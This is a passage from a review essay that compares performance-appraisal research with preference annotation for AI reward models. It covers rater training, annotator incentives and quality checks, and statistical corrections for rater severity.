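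But a shared position can't explain everything. Hoffman and colleagues also expected individual raters to still have large effects, and two people in the same office often disagree about a third. Some of this disagreement may come from seeing different behaviour, and some is probably bias. To separate the two, a company would need a record of what each rater had seen, which it rarely has.

Hoffman and colleagues describe these individual effects as robust to attempts to reduce them, but one of the reviews they cite is the 1994 meta-analysis in which frame-of-reference training made ratings clearly more accurate. Training can bring raters closer to a standard and still leave large differences between them. The 58% and 72% figures come from ratings at work, not from a comparison of trained and untrained raters, so they don't measure how much raters still differ after training.

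Performance appraisers may disagree because they saw different parts of an employee's work. That explanation mostly doesn't apply to preference annotation, where two annotators who judge the same pair see the same text. If they still disagree, they may have noticed different things, know different things or want different things from a chatbot. Training can help with attention and can sometimes fill a gap in knowledge. Whether it should change what people want is a separate question.

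### Applying a rule or reporting a view

Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues (2021) argue in *Two Contrasting Data Annotation Paradigms for Subjective NLP Tasks* that developers should decide whether a task is prescriptive or descriptive before they collect any labels. In a prescriptive task, annotators apply a rule that somebody else has written, whatever they think of it. A social media company needs such labels for software that enforces its content policy. In a descriptive task, annotators report their own views, as in a survey. A researcher needs these labels to find out what different people consider hateful.

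Röttger and colleagues randomly divided 60 annotators into three groups of 20, and each group labelled the same 200 Twitter posts as hateful or not.

| Question | Guidance | Average agreement | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do you personally feel this post is hateful? | None | 73.9% | 0.20 |
| Does this post meet the criteria for hate speech? | Short definition | 72.5% | 0.15 |
| Does this post meet the criteria for hate speech? | Detailed guidelines | 93.7% | 0.78 |

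The group with the short definition was told to apply criteria, but its members agreed with each other no more than people who were reporting their feelings. The two groups also didn't differ systematically in which posts they disagreed about. The short definition was apparently so vague that people relied on their own views. Many instructions to preference annotators are about as brief, telling them to choose the more "helpful" answer and explaining in a sentence or two what that means.

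The rise in kappa from 0.15 to 0.78 shows greater agreement. Röttger and colleagues did not measure accuracy, and no neutral authority could supply correct labels for hate speech. This is less of a problem in a prescriptive task, because the guidelines define the right answer and disagreement means that someone has misapplied them or they are unclear. Outsiders can also read the guidelines and object to them, which they can't do with annotators' unwritten standards.

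Frame-of-reference training suits prescriptive tasks because it teaches one standard and corrects people who depart from it. In a descriptive task, which is meant to record people's own views, the same training would bias the results, like coaching people before an opinion poll. Suppose 60 of 100 users like a joke at the end of an answer and 40 don't. If annotators learn from reference labels that favour the joke, nearly all of them will choose the answer that includes it. Their agreement will make the labels look excellent, but the developer won't learn from them that 40% of users don't like the joke.

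Calibration tests cause the same problem. Röttger and colleagues point out that when annotators are supposed to give their own views, agreement can't measure their performance. A company that required 80% agreement would turn away people for having unusual opinions. It would do better to focus on whom it recruits and how many. A representative picture of opinion can take dozens or hundreds of annotators per item, and one project that Röttger and colleagues cite collected labels from 641 people for 15 examples. Descriptive annotators might still need training, for example in how to use the form or look up a fact, as long as it doesn't tell them which answer to prefer.

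Preference annotation often mixes the two kinds of task. "Which answer is better?" could mean better by the company's rules or in the annotator's opinion. A developer may have a rule that the chatbot must not invent sources, but no policy on jokes, and still collect a single label that covers both. Röttger and colleagues warn that data collected without deciding between rules and opinion neither records a range of views nor reflects one consistently. If the developer asked about the rule and about taste separately, it could train annotators on the first question and let them use their own judgment on the second.

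### Teaching people how to choose

Training can instruct people, by teaching them a rule they knowingly apply, or influence them, by shifting their answers while they think they are still giving their own view. *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* reports experiments with both, using a simple driving game.

Participants learned that a vehicle on a grid loses a point for each move, gains a point for each coin and gains 50 for reaching its goal. They then compared pairs of short paths. The researchers wanted some people to prefer the path that collected more points and others to prefer the path whose decisions were closer to the best possible ones.

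These rules can conflict. Suppose one path makes three moves away from the goal and picks up three coins, for a total of 0 points. Another makes three moves towards the goal and picks up nothing, for −3. The first path is ahead so far, but it ends six moves further from the goal, so if there are no more coins, it will finish 3 points behind.

The researchers tried three ways of changing people's choices, each with a randomly assigned control group. One was training, in which people learned to calculate one of the two quantities, practised with feedback and then judged 50 pairs. Each group had only ten people, but the choices of both trained groups followed the quantity they had learned significantly more closely than the control group's choices did.

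In another version, people saw one of the two quantities for each path, but nobody told them to use it. With about 40 people per group, their choices moved significantly towards the quantity they saw, which is closer to influence than to following an instruction.

The last version changed only the question. The control group saw "Which path do you prefer?", while others saw "Which path has better immediate outcomes?" or "Which path reflects better decision-making?" The wording about outcomes had a small but significant effect, and the one about decision-making had no clear effect. When the researchers added tunnels that sent the vehicle to a random place, a question meant to encourage one rule pushed people significantly towards a different one. A company that rewrites its question to get better labels should check how the new wording affects them.

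Following the rule more closely did not always produce a better reward model. The model trained on labels from people taught to choose by better decisions led to near-optimal driving more often than the model trained on the control group's labels. The model from people taught to choose by points so far did worse than the control group's, even though training had made these annotators more alike and they had followed the rule they were taught. The researchers attribute this to the points rule, which can make it hard to work out the underlying rewards from people's choices.

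The training also carried over only partly to a new game with a spaceship and different scoring. People who had learned the points rule still followed it, but those who had learned the decision rule followed it no more closely than the control group did, and reported more trouble concentrating. They may have been tired, since the decision rule takes more work to calculate. They also had less room to improve, because untrained people already chose based on good decisions fairly often.

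The researchers say they don't want to change what people value, only how people turn those values into choices. This is easy to accept in the driving game, because everyone learned the value of a coin beforehand. The qualities of a chatbot answer have no preset values, so teaching an annotator how much a warm tone should count against a missing detail is hard to distinguish from telling the annotator what to value. That may be fine for a prescriptive task, but the developer should then describe the labels as its own policy and not as what people prefer.

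### Changing what annotators believe about the AI

A developer can also change raters' choices without mentioning any standard, by changing what raters believe about the system they are training. Dandekar, Deshmukh and colleagues (2025) tested this in *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF* with videos of a self-driving car. One group saw the car drive perfectly, another saw it drift across lanes and crash, and a third saw no video. Everyone then compared 15 pairs of clips. Both clips in a pair showed legal driving on the same route, but in one the car drove faster and left less room for error.

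People who had seen the crash preferred the cautious clips more than people who had seen the perfect drive. The effect was small. If you picked one person at random from each group, the chance that the one who saw the crash was more cautious would be 31 percentage points higher than the chance that the other person was. Neither group differed significantly from the people who saw no video.

The analysis included only 138 of the 259 participants, mostly because others failed attention checks. It also included only the answers they gave with extreme confidence. Excluding so many people after random assignment makes the result less secure, though a single video could plausibly shift people's opinion of a car they knew nothing about.

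Such a shift isn't necessarily bad. Whether a fast route along a cliff is a good choice depends on whether the car ever slips. Dandekar and colleagues argue that people should judge with the car's real abilities in mind, and they tested this in a simulation with artificial labels. When the simulated agent moved at random half the time, labels based on that rate gave an average score of −7.36, compared with −8.45 for labels based on perfect control. But when the agent moved at random a tenth of the time, labels based on perfect control worked better.

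Dandekar and colleagues distinguish truthful calibration from manipulation by whether the examples represent what the system actually does. Unfiltered samples of its recent behaviour would inform people, while a selection that hides its failures would manipulate them. By that test, the experiment was closer to manipulation, because the researchers chose the perfect drive and the crash to create opposite impressions. It shows that exposure to examples can change people's choices, but it does not show whether representative examples would improve real labels.

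A training session for preference annotators could accidentally have the same effect. If most of the worked examples show the chatbot inventing quotations, annotators may come to distrust any answer that contains a quotation, even a real one. This is an inference from judgments of driving. A developer could reduce the risk by adding a random sample of the chatbot's recent answers to the examples chosen to teach a point.

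### When there may be no preference to report

Both lines of research assume that people have a preference that training might express, correct or override. *Position* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) questions this, drawing on decades of survey research showing that people often answer questions on which they have no opinion, or form an opinion on the spot from whatever the question brings to mind.

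Some of their examples are hard to explain any other way. In PRISM, a collection of people's ratings of chatbot replies, one person rated the same exchange of greetings 10, 50 and 100 out of 100 on three occasions. In PluriHarms, where people rate how harmful a request is, one person gave 100 to a request for help sabotaging a nuclear reactor and 0 to much the same request in different words. A person's ratings of two requests with the same meaning differed by more than 30 points 16.7% of the time.

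Carelessness may explain part of this, although Ghafouri and colleagues report that the inconsistency persisted among people who passed attention checks. They also sorted 44 cases from PRISM in which someone rated identical exchanges differently, and judged that 25 reflected no real preference. They based that judgment largely on what the exchange was about, assuming that nobody has a stable opinion of a greeting, which is reasonable but hard to prove from the ratings.

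In PluriHarms, the more consistent half of the annotators rated requests about 13 points more harmful on average than the less consistent half. Removing highly inconsistent annotators to reduce noise also made the remaining group stricter, and it changed the majority's verdict on whether a request was harmful for 18.6% of requests.

The stricter verdicts aren't necessarily right. Consistent annotators may be stricter because they thought harder about harm, but the scale could also explain some of the link, because a person who rates nearly every request between 90 and 100 has little room to be inconsistent. Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether removing or down-weighting inconsistent annotators would improve a reward model. They also found that personal characteristics barely predicted inconsistency, so a company couldn't avoid the problem by recruiting a certain kind of person.

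A consistency check can also miss a disagreement about what the question means. One annotator may take "helpful" to mean informative and another emotionally supportive, and both may apply their own reading consistently. Training is clearly useful here if the developer knows which meaning it wants, because it can teach annotators that meaning.

Training can create a preference in an annotator who had no settled view. For example, an annotator with no opinion on whether a chatbot should mention a user's mood may learn from the reference labels that it should, and then choose responses on that basis with complete confidence. In later checks, this annotator would be consistent and agree with colleagues. A developer who took the labels as evidence of what people want would be measuring the effect of its own training.

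A company could look for this by asking annotators, before and after training, which answer the guidelines favour and which they would want for themselves, on a small share of pairs. It would repeat some pairs to see whether the personal choices are stable, and ask an untrained group the same questions at the same times. If training only teaches annotators the guidelines, their choices about what the guidelines favour should move towards the reference labels, while their personal choices should change no more than the untrained group's.

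## Why do trained raters still give poor ratings at work?

A manager who knows which score the guidelines call for may still give a different one, to avoid an argument or protect a weak employee's pay rise. The experiments with students and videos couldn't detect this because the ratings had no consequences. A few researchers have trained working people instead, but most of those ratings seem to have had no consequences either.

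### Training people who have jobs

In *Impact of frame-of-reference and behavioral observation training on alternative training effectiveness criteria*, Noonan and Sulsky (2001) randomly assigned Canadian military personnel to frame-of-reference training, frame-of-reference plus behavioural observation training, or a control session. Frame-of-reference training made ratings more accurate. Adding observation training helped people report what someone had done, but didn't significantly improve their ratings. Trainees still knew the material four months later, but that doesn't show they were applying it.

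This is good evidence that the training works on people other than students. But researchers can measure accuracy only where they have reference scores, so the participants presumably rated prepared examples rather than the people they commanded.

Rosales Sánchez and colleagues repeated their student experiment with 42 employees, most of them managers or professionals, who rated an office worker in a video. One group had frame-of-reference training, another had that plus error and observation training, and a third had no training. The table shows how far each group's ratings were, on average, from those of three experts. "Helping" includes supporting colleagues.

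| | Before | After training | A month later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assigned tasks (scale 1–9): frame-of-reference | 1.0 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| Assigned tasks: combined programme | 0.7 | 0.4 | 0.2 |
| Assigned tasks: no training | 1.1 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Helping (scale 1–7): frame-of-reference | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.6 |
| Helping: combined programme | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.2 |
| Helping: no training | 0.6 | 0.9 | 0.9 |

After the training, the combined group's ratings were significantly closer to the experts' than the untrained group's were on both measures. But they were already closer before the training, and the employees had joined groups according to when they were free. Rosales Sánchez and colleagues report no significant difference in how much the groups improved on the task ratings. They do report one for the helping ratings, but part of it arose because the untrained group got worse. The result is encouraging,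 but much weaker than it looks in the final column.

The untrained group's task ratings also improved a little, perhaps because people get better at a test by taking it again. Another research team controlled for this by testing everyone twice before training and once afterwards. Accuracy improved more than repeated testing could explain, both for 58 students and for 45 working people. The team used general training materials instead of writing new ones for a particular employer, which would make the programme cheaper to copy.

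Training can also change ratings without making them more accurate. *Examiner training and calibration for simulated clinical examinations*, a review of research on medical and similar exams, describes a 2014 experiment by Weitz and colleagues. Twenty-one doctors scored videos of 242 medical students performing a physical examination. The doctors who attended a 90-minute workshop scored more severely than the others, but their scores were not measurably closer to an expert panel's. With so few doctors, the experiment could have missed a small improvement.

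*Using Web-Based Frame-of-Reference Training to Decrease Biases in Personality-Based Job Analysis* (Aguinis, Mazurkiewicz and Heggestad, 2009) reports a larger randomised experiment with 96 administrative assistants and 95 supervisors in a US city government. The employees judged whether behaviours such as starting conversations with strangers were essential, helpful or unnecessary in their jobs, but didn't rate anyone's work. The experiment measured only whether these judgments shifted. Employers can use such judgments to decide whom to hire, so an outgoing clerk who thinks every clerk must be outgoing could distort the choice.

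Some assistants and supervisors took a short online course that taught them to think about everyone who did the job and gave them a practice question with feedback. Trained assistants rated the traits as less necessary than untrained ones did ($d = 0.44$), and so did trained supervisors ($d = 0.68$). We can't tell whether the lower ratings were more accurate, because nobody knew how necessary the traits were. The course may simply have taught people to give lower ratings, since one of its examples explained why a tidy work area should count as "helpful" and not "essential".

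The other result is harder to explain that way. The correlation between a person's own personality and the traits they considered necessary was .27 among untrained assistants and .07 among trained ones. Among supervisors, it was .30 without training and .09 with it. Lowering every rating by the same amount wouldn't change a correlation, so the training probably made people rely less on their own personality when judging which traits were necessary. Even so, more than a third of the trained employees said afterwards that they had thought mostly of their own experience.

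### Able or willing?

Padgett (1988), in *Performance Appraisal in Context*, distinguishes how well an employee performed, what the manager privately thinks of that performance, and what the manager writes on the form. A rating can be wrong because the manager misjudged the performance, or because the manager judged it well but had a reason to hide that judgment. Frame-of-reference training addresses misjudgment, but it gives managers no new reason to rate honestly.

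Managers have admitted to distorting ratings deliberately. *Where all the Children are Above Average* (Jawahar and Williams, 1998) describes interviews, published by Longenecker, Sims and Gioia in 1987, in which managers said they sometimes raised ratings to reward people they liked, encourage loyalty or advance their own plans, and sometimes lowered them to punish a good but rebellious employee. Padgett adds that managers were very reluctant to lower ratings deliberately because they expected trouble afterwards. *Employee Reactions to Perceived Political Motives in Performance Appraisal* divides these motives into those that serve the manager and those that serve the employee, such as getting someone a deserved promotion.

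The psychologists Murphy and Cleveland explain this by arguing that managers use ratings to get results they want. A manager may want to motivate the employee, keep a good relationship, make the team look successful, or live up to a self-image as someone with high standards. Few organisations reward managers for rating accurately, and most of these goals favour high ratings. A low rating can mean less money for the employee, ruin their working relationship with the manager, and suggest that the manager runs a poor team.

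Research by Wang, Wong and Kwong, summarised by the Hong Kong University of Science and Technology (HKUST, 2010), showed that managers' goals distort the ratings of strong and weak performers differently. A manager may inflate one person's rating and deflate another's, so an employer can't recover the manager's honest opinion by taking half a point off every rating.

Padgett tried to directly measure the gap between managers' private opinions and their official ratings. In interviews, 124 managers each gave an honest appraisal of one employee, which Padgett compared with that employee's latest official rating. The gap depended on how free managers felt to be honest and how they expected the employee to react. It also depended, less directly, on whether they could document their criticisms and what the rating would mean for the employee.

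Managers may not give a completely honest appraisal even in an interview, and some employees may have improved or got worse since their last official rating. Managers who inflate ratings may also say they weren't free to be honest just to excuse themselves. But the comparison can help show whether managers hold back their private opinions, which the video experiments can't do because a student rating an actor has no reason to hold back.

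### What happens when ratings count

If managers inflate ratings on purpose, they should do so more when the ratings affect pay or promotion than when they are only for research or staff development. Individual studies had mixed results, so Jawahar and Williams combined 22 of them, with 57,775 participants in total. Ratings that affected pay or promotion were higher by $d = 0.25$, or 0.32 after a correction for unreliable ratings. Three studies supplied 92% of the participants, so Jawahar and Williams gave every study equal weight.

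The effect varied a lot with the setting:

| Setting | How much higher ratings were when they counted ($d$, corrected) |
|---|---|
| Real organisations | 0.41 |
| Laboratories | 0.09 |
| Raters from organisations | 0.50 |
| Student raters | 0.22 |
| Raters observed the person directly | 0.41 |
| Raters read a written description | 0.15 |
| Raters watched a video | −0.04 |
| Managers rating subordinates | 0.40 |
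| Subordinates rating managers | 0.09 |

Some of these figures are uncertain, because only two studies used videos and only six took place in laboratories, but they are consistent with each other. The purpose of the rating mattered most when real managers rated their own staff and hardly mattered under the conditions of a typical training experiment. Those experiments can therefore show that training improves judgment, but they leave out much of what makes ratings inaccurate at work.

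Frame-of-reference training improves accuracy by about half a standard deviation on average, and the purpose of a rating has an effect of about the same size on working raters. The two effects can't be assumed to cancel out, because the first is a gain in accuracy and the second is a rise in the level of ratings. Jawahar and Williams didn't measure accuracy. They assumed that people are more honest when nothing depends on the rating, which is plausible, but a manager may also take less care over a form that nobody will use.

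Better forms may not help much either. Some employers have used forced-choice scales, which are meant to make it hard to inflate a rating deliberately. The purpose of a rating had a smaller effect on forced-choice scales (0.18) than on ordinary rating scales (0.34), but only three studies used forced-choice scales, and the difference could be due to chance.

### Should employers give up on ratings?

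In a public debate in 2015, published the following year, industrial psychologists argued over whether companies should abolish performance ratings. The side for abolition called ratings a failed experiment and listed rater training among the disappointing attempts to rescue them. They accepted that raters become a bit less lenient when warned about leniency and agree a bit more when taught a shared standard. But they argued that neither kind of training had markedly improved ratings in organisations, because it taught skills when the problem was motivation.

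They also pointed out that two raters' scores for the same employee typically correlate at only about .50. By the standard formula, averaging five such raters' scores would raise reliability to .83, but few employees have five managers who know their work equally well.

Defenders of ratings replied that managers judge their staff whether or not they fill in a form. Some companies that claim to have abolished ratings still ask managers to recommend a percentage pay rise, which works as a rating. Without scores, a company would have to decide on raises and promotions from written comments, which are even less reliable. The defenders wanted to improve the system instead, for example by holding calibration sessions in which managers justify their ratings to one another and by rewarding managers who appraise their staff well.

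Gorman, Cunningham and colleagues (2016) replied in *Time To Change the Bathwater* without taking a side. They found both sides' arguments strong but thought that misunderstandings about measurement persisted in the field and that psychologists should re-examine their assumptions.

The critics of ratings said that training had not markedly improved ratings in organisations, but they also said that accuracy is prohibitively difficult to measure there. If so, a real improvement could easily have gone unnoticed. The experiments give good reason to think that training improves managers' judgment. The research on the purpose of ratings gives good reason to think that much of this improvement never appears in the ratings they submit, though nobody has shown how much.

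The defenders' proposals go beyond skill. Having to explain a 5 to colleagues gives a manager a reason to be honest that a training course doesn't. Jawahar and Williams also suggest holding managers accountable for their ratings, though they note that little research existed on how to do this reliably in real organisations. Accountability could backfire if managers start defending their own teams' ratings against everyone else's.

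### What do preference annotators want?

Managers inflate ratings mainly because of how employees might react, for example by sulking, resigning or asking for a raise. Preference annotators rate chatbots, so they don't have this reason. In this respect, the laboratory experiments are more like preference annotation than management.

Annotators have other motives, though. Crowdsourcing sites such as Mechanical Turk pay by the task, which rewards speed. OpenAI's summary project dropped people for working slowly or disagreeing with the researchers, and such policies also give annotators a reason to hurry and to guess what the researchers want.

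The threat of removal may not be enough to make people careful. Suppose a company tests each annotator on 20 hidden pairs a week and removes anyone who matches fewer than 16 of the reference labels. A careful annotator matches 85% of the labels. If the same person skimmed, they would match only 75% but finish three times as many pairs. On a six-week project, the careful annotator would last an average of 4 weeks and the skimmer 1.7. If the company pays per pair, the skimmer would earn as much in 1.7 weeks as a careful annotator would in 5.1, and could then move to another project. With hourly pay, the skimmer would earn less than half as much as the careful annotator.

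Guessing what the checker wants can help when annotators are meant to apply the company's rules, but not when they are meant to give their own opinions. Even with rules, an annotator who guesses may notice that the reference labels usually favour longer answers and stop reading closely.

A company could measure these effects by varying the purpose it gives for the labels, as the appraisal researchers did. It could tell a random half of its annotators that a batch counts towards their quality score, and the other half that the batch is for research and can't affect their pay or future work. If the second group's labels are less accurate, the quality checks are probably keeping people careful. If the second group is just as accurate but chooses longer answers less often, the checks are probably encouraging annotators to use length as a shortcut.

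### Checking effort and paying for it

Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *How Humans Help LLMs*, study how a company should check and pay annotators when it can't see how hard they are trying. In their mathematical model, an annotator judges a share $\eta$ of the pairs carefully and picks at random on the rest. The company can compare the labels with an expert's, or show the annotator some pairs twice and count how often the two labels match. The chances of a match are

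$$P(\text{same label as expert}) = \frac{1 + \bar{c}\,\eta}{2} \qquad P(\text{same label twice}) = \frac{1 + (1-\delta)\,\eta}{2}$$

Here $\bar{c}$ is high when the annotator and the expert both have clear preferences and usually share them. For a single pair it is $4(p - \tfrac12)(p_e - \tfrac12)$, where $p$ is the chance that a careful annotator chooses the first answer and $p_e$ is the chance that the expert does. A careful annotator who labels the same pair twice gives different labels with probability $\delta/2$.

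Suppose each pair has one answer that a careful annotator and an expert each have an 80% chance of choosing. Then $\bar{c}$ is 0.36. The table compares an annotator who is always careful with one who is careful 80% of the time. The last column estimates roughly how many pairs a company would have to check to tell them apart with a 5% chance of error in each direction.

| Check | Matches if always careful | Matches if careful 80% of the time | Pairs needed |
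|---|---|---|---|
| Against an expert | 68% | 64% | about 1,900 |
| Against the annotator's own earlier label, if careful annotators repeat 95% of labels | 95% | 86% | about 110 |
| The same, if careful annotators repeat 80% of labels | 80% | 74% | about 530 |

Checking against an expert is inefficient here because an honest disagreement looks the same as a careless label. Liu and colleagues examined four datasets of real preferences and found that, on three of them, even the best possible test would need 100 to 500 checked labels per annotator. The fourth needed far fewer because most of its pairs had a clearly better answer. If an annotator labels 1,000 pairs a week, experts would have to recheck a few hundred of them, and the company could reasonably have the experts do the labelling instead.

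Repeating pairs is cheaper, but the comparison in the model relies on two assumptions that favor repetition. The model assumes that careful people seldom contradict themselves, which is doubtful for close pairs, and the last row of the table shows how much this matters. It also assumes that careless people choose at random, but an annotator in a hurry is more likely to use a shortcut, such as always picking the longer answer. That annotator would label a repeated pair the same way every time without reading either answer, and so would appear to be the most careful person on the team.

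Liu and colleagues then compare two ways for the company to pay for quality: a fixed bonus for everyone who passes a check, or pay that rises steadily with measured quality. Both leave the company worse off than if it could see effort directly, but the loss shrinks as it checks more labels. With 100 times as many checks, the loss falls about a hundredfold under steadily rising pay, but only somewhat more than tenfold under a fixed bonus. This result assumes people can adjust their effort gradually. Earlier theoretical work, in which workers chose between a few fixed levels of effort, favoured the fixed bonus.

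The model shows how pay should work if annotators respond to money as it assumes. It can't show how much a real annotator's labels would improve for an extra dollar or worsen under a tight deadline. Either kind of bonus also rewards whatever the check measures. An annotator who earns more for repeating earlier labels has a reason to adopt a simple rule and stick to it, and one who earns more for matching an expert has a reason to hide unusual opinions.

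## Can statistics correct what training leaves?

Pay and checks can make raters try harder, but raters who try hard can still differ in severity. Testing programmes often accept these differences and correct the scores afterwards, for example with the many-facet Rasch model. The correction only works if the raters have scored some of the same work.

### Why raters need shared work

Suppose four raters score four essays, and each score is simply the essay's quality minus the rater's severity.

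| | Essay 1 | Essay 2 | Essay 3 | Essay 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rater A | 4 | 5 | – | – |
| Rater B, unlinked design | 3 | 4 | – | – |
| Rater B, linked design | 3 | 4 | 4 | – |
| Rater C | – | – | 3 | 4 |
| Rater D | – | – | 2 | 3 |

In the unlinked design, A is clearly one point more lenient than B, and C is one point more lenient than D. But nothing connects the two pairs. Essays 1 and 2 average 4 and Essays 3 and 4 average 3, either because the second two are worse or because C and D are harsher. If $Q$ is an essay's quality, $S$ is a rater's severity and $c$ is any number at all, then

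$$(Q + c) - (S + c) = Q - S$$

Adding $c$ to the quality of Essays 3 and 4 and to the severity of C and D changes none of the scores, so the company can't work out $c$ from them. Collecting more essays in the same way wouldn't help unless the company assigned them to the pairs at random and could assume that both pairs got equally good work.

In the linked design, B also scores Essay 3 and gives it a 4. C gave it a 3, so B is one point more lenient than C. On B's scale, C's scores of 3 and 4 for the last two essays become 4 and 5, which makes them better than the first two, at 3 and 4. If B had given Essay 3 a 2 instead, the last two would be worse than the first two. The comparison here depends on that one score, so a real design needs many essays scored by both raters.

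Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish suggest having three to five annotators rate each output, but warn that this isn't enough if the outputs one group of annotators rates never go to anyone outside the group. A company that splits its annotators into teams could solve this by giving every team some of the same outputs.

### A new ranking of OpenAI's summaries

Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish tried this kind of correction on 6,312 ratings of news summaries from OpenAI's project. The 15 raters scored summaries from 19 sources, including AI models trained in different ways, human writers, and a baseline that copied the first three sentences of the article. The modest weighted kappas mentioned earlier, from .31 to .50, come from the 371 summaries that at least two raters scored.

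T5, which had learned from example summaries, had the highest raw average of any AI model. Another model trained on examples came second, and one trained with human feedback came third. After the adjustment for severity and centrality, two human-feedback models ranked above all the other models, including T5, and above the human-written summaries. Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish conclude that raw averages could lead a developer to choose the wrong system, and that some systems looked strong only because lenient raters had scored them.

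There are several reasons to doubt the new ranking, which would mean that human feedback worked better than OpenAI's own evaluation suggested. Most raters scored all 19 summaries of each article they judged, so a severe rater would have lowered all 19 sources by about the same amount. Correcting for severity should therefore hardly change the order, unless the exceptions were numerous or very unevenly spread across sources.

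A more serious problem is that Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish fitted a separate model to each source's scores. They tried to fit one model to all the sources together, but it could not be estimated. Each separate model puts quality and severity on its own scale, so the 19 results are like 19 unlinked groups of essays. Ranking the sources requires a common scale, which could be set, for instance, by giving each rater the same severity in every model. The paper describes no such step, even in its appendices, which list the sources, reproduce the scoring instructions and check the model's assumptions.

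Each fit also had few summaries connecting its raters. Many summaries had only one rater, and the 371 double-rated summaries were spread over 19 sources, or about 20 each. Connecting 15 raters takes at least 14 shared summaries if two people score each one, so there were few to spare. One of the human-feedback models had also already moved from third place to second in a simpler analysis that ignored who the raters were, so part of the reshuffle came from how the statistical models convert scores on a 7-point scale into estimates of quality.

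Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish call their results a proof of concept, which seems right. The results show that the raters differed and that a ranking can depend on the statistical model, but they are weak evidence that the human-feedback summaries were better than the human-written ones. A simpler check avoids most of these problems. For each article, an analyst could subtract the score a rater gave one source from the score the same rater gave another, which removes that rater's severity without having to estimate it.

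### A new reviewer who hid an improvement

Zhang and Esposito (2026), in *Reliability of AI Agents*, had a better-connected set of scores for an AI agent that interviews job candidates by video for the recruitment firm micro1. Between March and August 2026, reviewers watched 2,611 recorded interviews in 14 batches and scored them on nine things, such as pauses, frozen video and the structure of the conversation.

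Reviewer A did all the scoring until 21 May and part of every batch after that. Reviewer B scored roughly half of each later batch, and a third reviewer scored part of one. B's overall scores were 0.79 standard deviations lower than A's for the same batches. The batch an interview came from explained only 1.4% of the variation in scores, but batch and reviewer together explained 16.2%.

The raw averages barely rose, by 0.002 standard deviations a month, while the averages adjusted for the reviewers rose by 0.102 a month. From 9 May to 10 August, the adjusted score rose by 0.48, but the raw average rose by only 0.13. Most of the difference came from B, the stricter reviewer, who scored 112 of the 260 interviews in the August batch (43%) and so lowered its raw average by about 0.34 (43% of 0.79). A manager who looked at the raw averages might have scrapped changes that were working.

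A single correction for B's severity would not have been enough, because B's severity varied by criterion. B was 1.40 standard deviations stricter than A about delays in the agent's replies, but only 0.13 stricter about the structure of the conversation. They agreed on whether the video had frozen, a matter of fact, but disagreed on how long a pause was too long. B also flagged fewer critical failures than A, despite being stricter overall. The TestDaF raters' severity varied by criterion in much the same way.

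Zhang and Esposito's adjustment assumes that each reviewer's severity stays constant. They could partly test this because A and B both scored nine of the batches. The gap between their scores ranged from 0.53 to 0.90 standard deviations, more variation than chance would produce, so the assumption isn't exactly true. It is probably close enough for a trend over several months, since B was stricter in all nine and the gap didn't steadily grow or shrink. A's scores alone, which need no adjustment for B, rose slightly faster, by 0.124 a month.

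The reviewers watched different interviews from the same batch, so the 0.79 also depends on neither of them having been given harder ones. And if both reviewers had gradually become more lenient, the agent would have seemed to improve even if it hadn't. Zhang and Esposito can't rule this out from the scores, but support tickets about interviews also fell by about 10% a month compared with tickets about technical issues. That makes a shared drift in the reviewers less likely to be the whole explanation, although the mix of candidates was changing too, which could have affected both the scores and the tickets.

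### Models that let raters change

Some statistical models allow for changes in raters over time. Earlier ones let a rater's severity drift. *Dynamic Extended Generalized Many-Facet Rasch Model* (Mignemi, Martinková and Paganin, 2026) adds two other kinds of change.

One effect is carry-over from the previous case. A rater who has just read an excellent essay may judge an average one more harshly than usual. The model estimates a separate carry-over for each rater. A rater whose carry-over is 0.2 will judge an essay 0.4 logits more severely than usual if the previous essay was two logits above average.

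The other is a change in how sharply a rater distinguishes good work from bad. Raters might get better at this as they learn and worse as they tire, so the model fits a smooth curve to it over the sequence of ratings. The ordinary many-facet Rasch model assumes that all raters distinguish equally well all the time.

Mignemi and colleagues tested the model on simulated data and applied it to a study of smell and an assessment of health-care professionals, but not to preference annotation. The model needs a record of who gave each rating and in what order, which released preference data usually lack. It also estimates many more quantities than the simpler models, so a small team on a six-week project may not produce enough ratings for it.

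Even a smooth curve could miss some of the changes in an annotator's state that *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* describes. The curve would show an annotator getting steadily more tired, but it might miss a single bad afternoon.

### What happens when a model learns from biased ratings?

Testing organisations also use human scores to train software that scores essays, much as AI developers use human preferences to train reward models. In *The Influence of Rater Effects in Training Sets on the Psychometric Quality*, Wind, Wolfe and colleagues (2018) used data from a large writing assessment and found that the software may reproduce effects such as severity and centrality in the human scores.

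The essay result is one of the closest parallels to reward-model training in the older research, but it isn't exact. A person's severity cancels out when they choose between two answers, so a reward model can't learn it from those choices, but it can learn that person's halo effect or preference for long answers. The result makes it more plausible that a reward model would reproduce such habits, but Wind and colleagues didn't test one.

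One response is to remove the worst data. Amorim, Cançado and Veloso (2018), in *Automated Essay Scoring in the Presence of Biased Ratings*, looked for signs of bias in raters' written comments and proposed leaving out essays whose scores might be biased. This could help if the bias is severe and easy to spot. But leaving out the less reliable annotators' labels didn't improve OpenAI's reward model for summaries, so cleaner data may not make up for having less.

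Another response is to keep all the scores and tell the software who gave each one. *Modeling and Analyzing Scorer Preferences in Short-Answer Math Questions* (2023) tried this with scorers who often disagreed. Accounting for each scorer's tendencies raised kappa by a little more than 0.02. This is a small gain in predicting the scores people gave, which may not be the scores the answers deserved.

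*PEBS* (2026) makes a similar proposal for reward models. Standard training ignores who gave each label, so the reward model learns the preferences of an average annotator, who may not resemble any real one. *PEBS* instead estimates a correction for each annotator and pulls it towards the group average when there isn't much data. The annotator's own estimate gets the weight

$$\omega = \frac{\tau^2}{\tau^2 + V}$$

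where $\tau^2$ measures how much annotators really differ and $V$ is the uncertainty in this annotator's estimate. Suppose $\tau^2$ is 0.2. After a few labels, $V$ might also be 0.2, so the weight is 0.5, and an annotator who seems to be one point away from the average gets a correction of half a point. With more labels, $V$ might fall to 0.05. The weight is then 0.8, and the correction grows to 0.8 points. This suits temporary teams, because it stops a company from overreacting to someone's first few labels.

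### Do model judges have the same problems?

Developers could use language models instead of human raters to judge the answers. Model judges don't get tired, and they can all score every answer, which makes linking easy. But they also differ in severity, more than trained people do.

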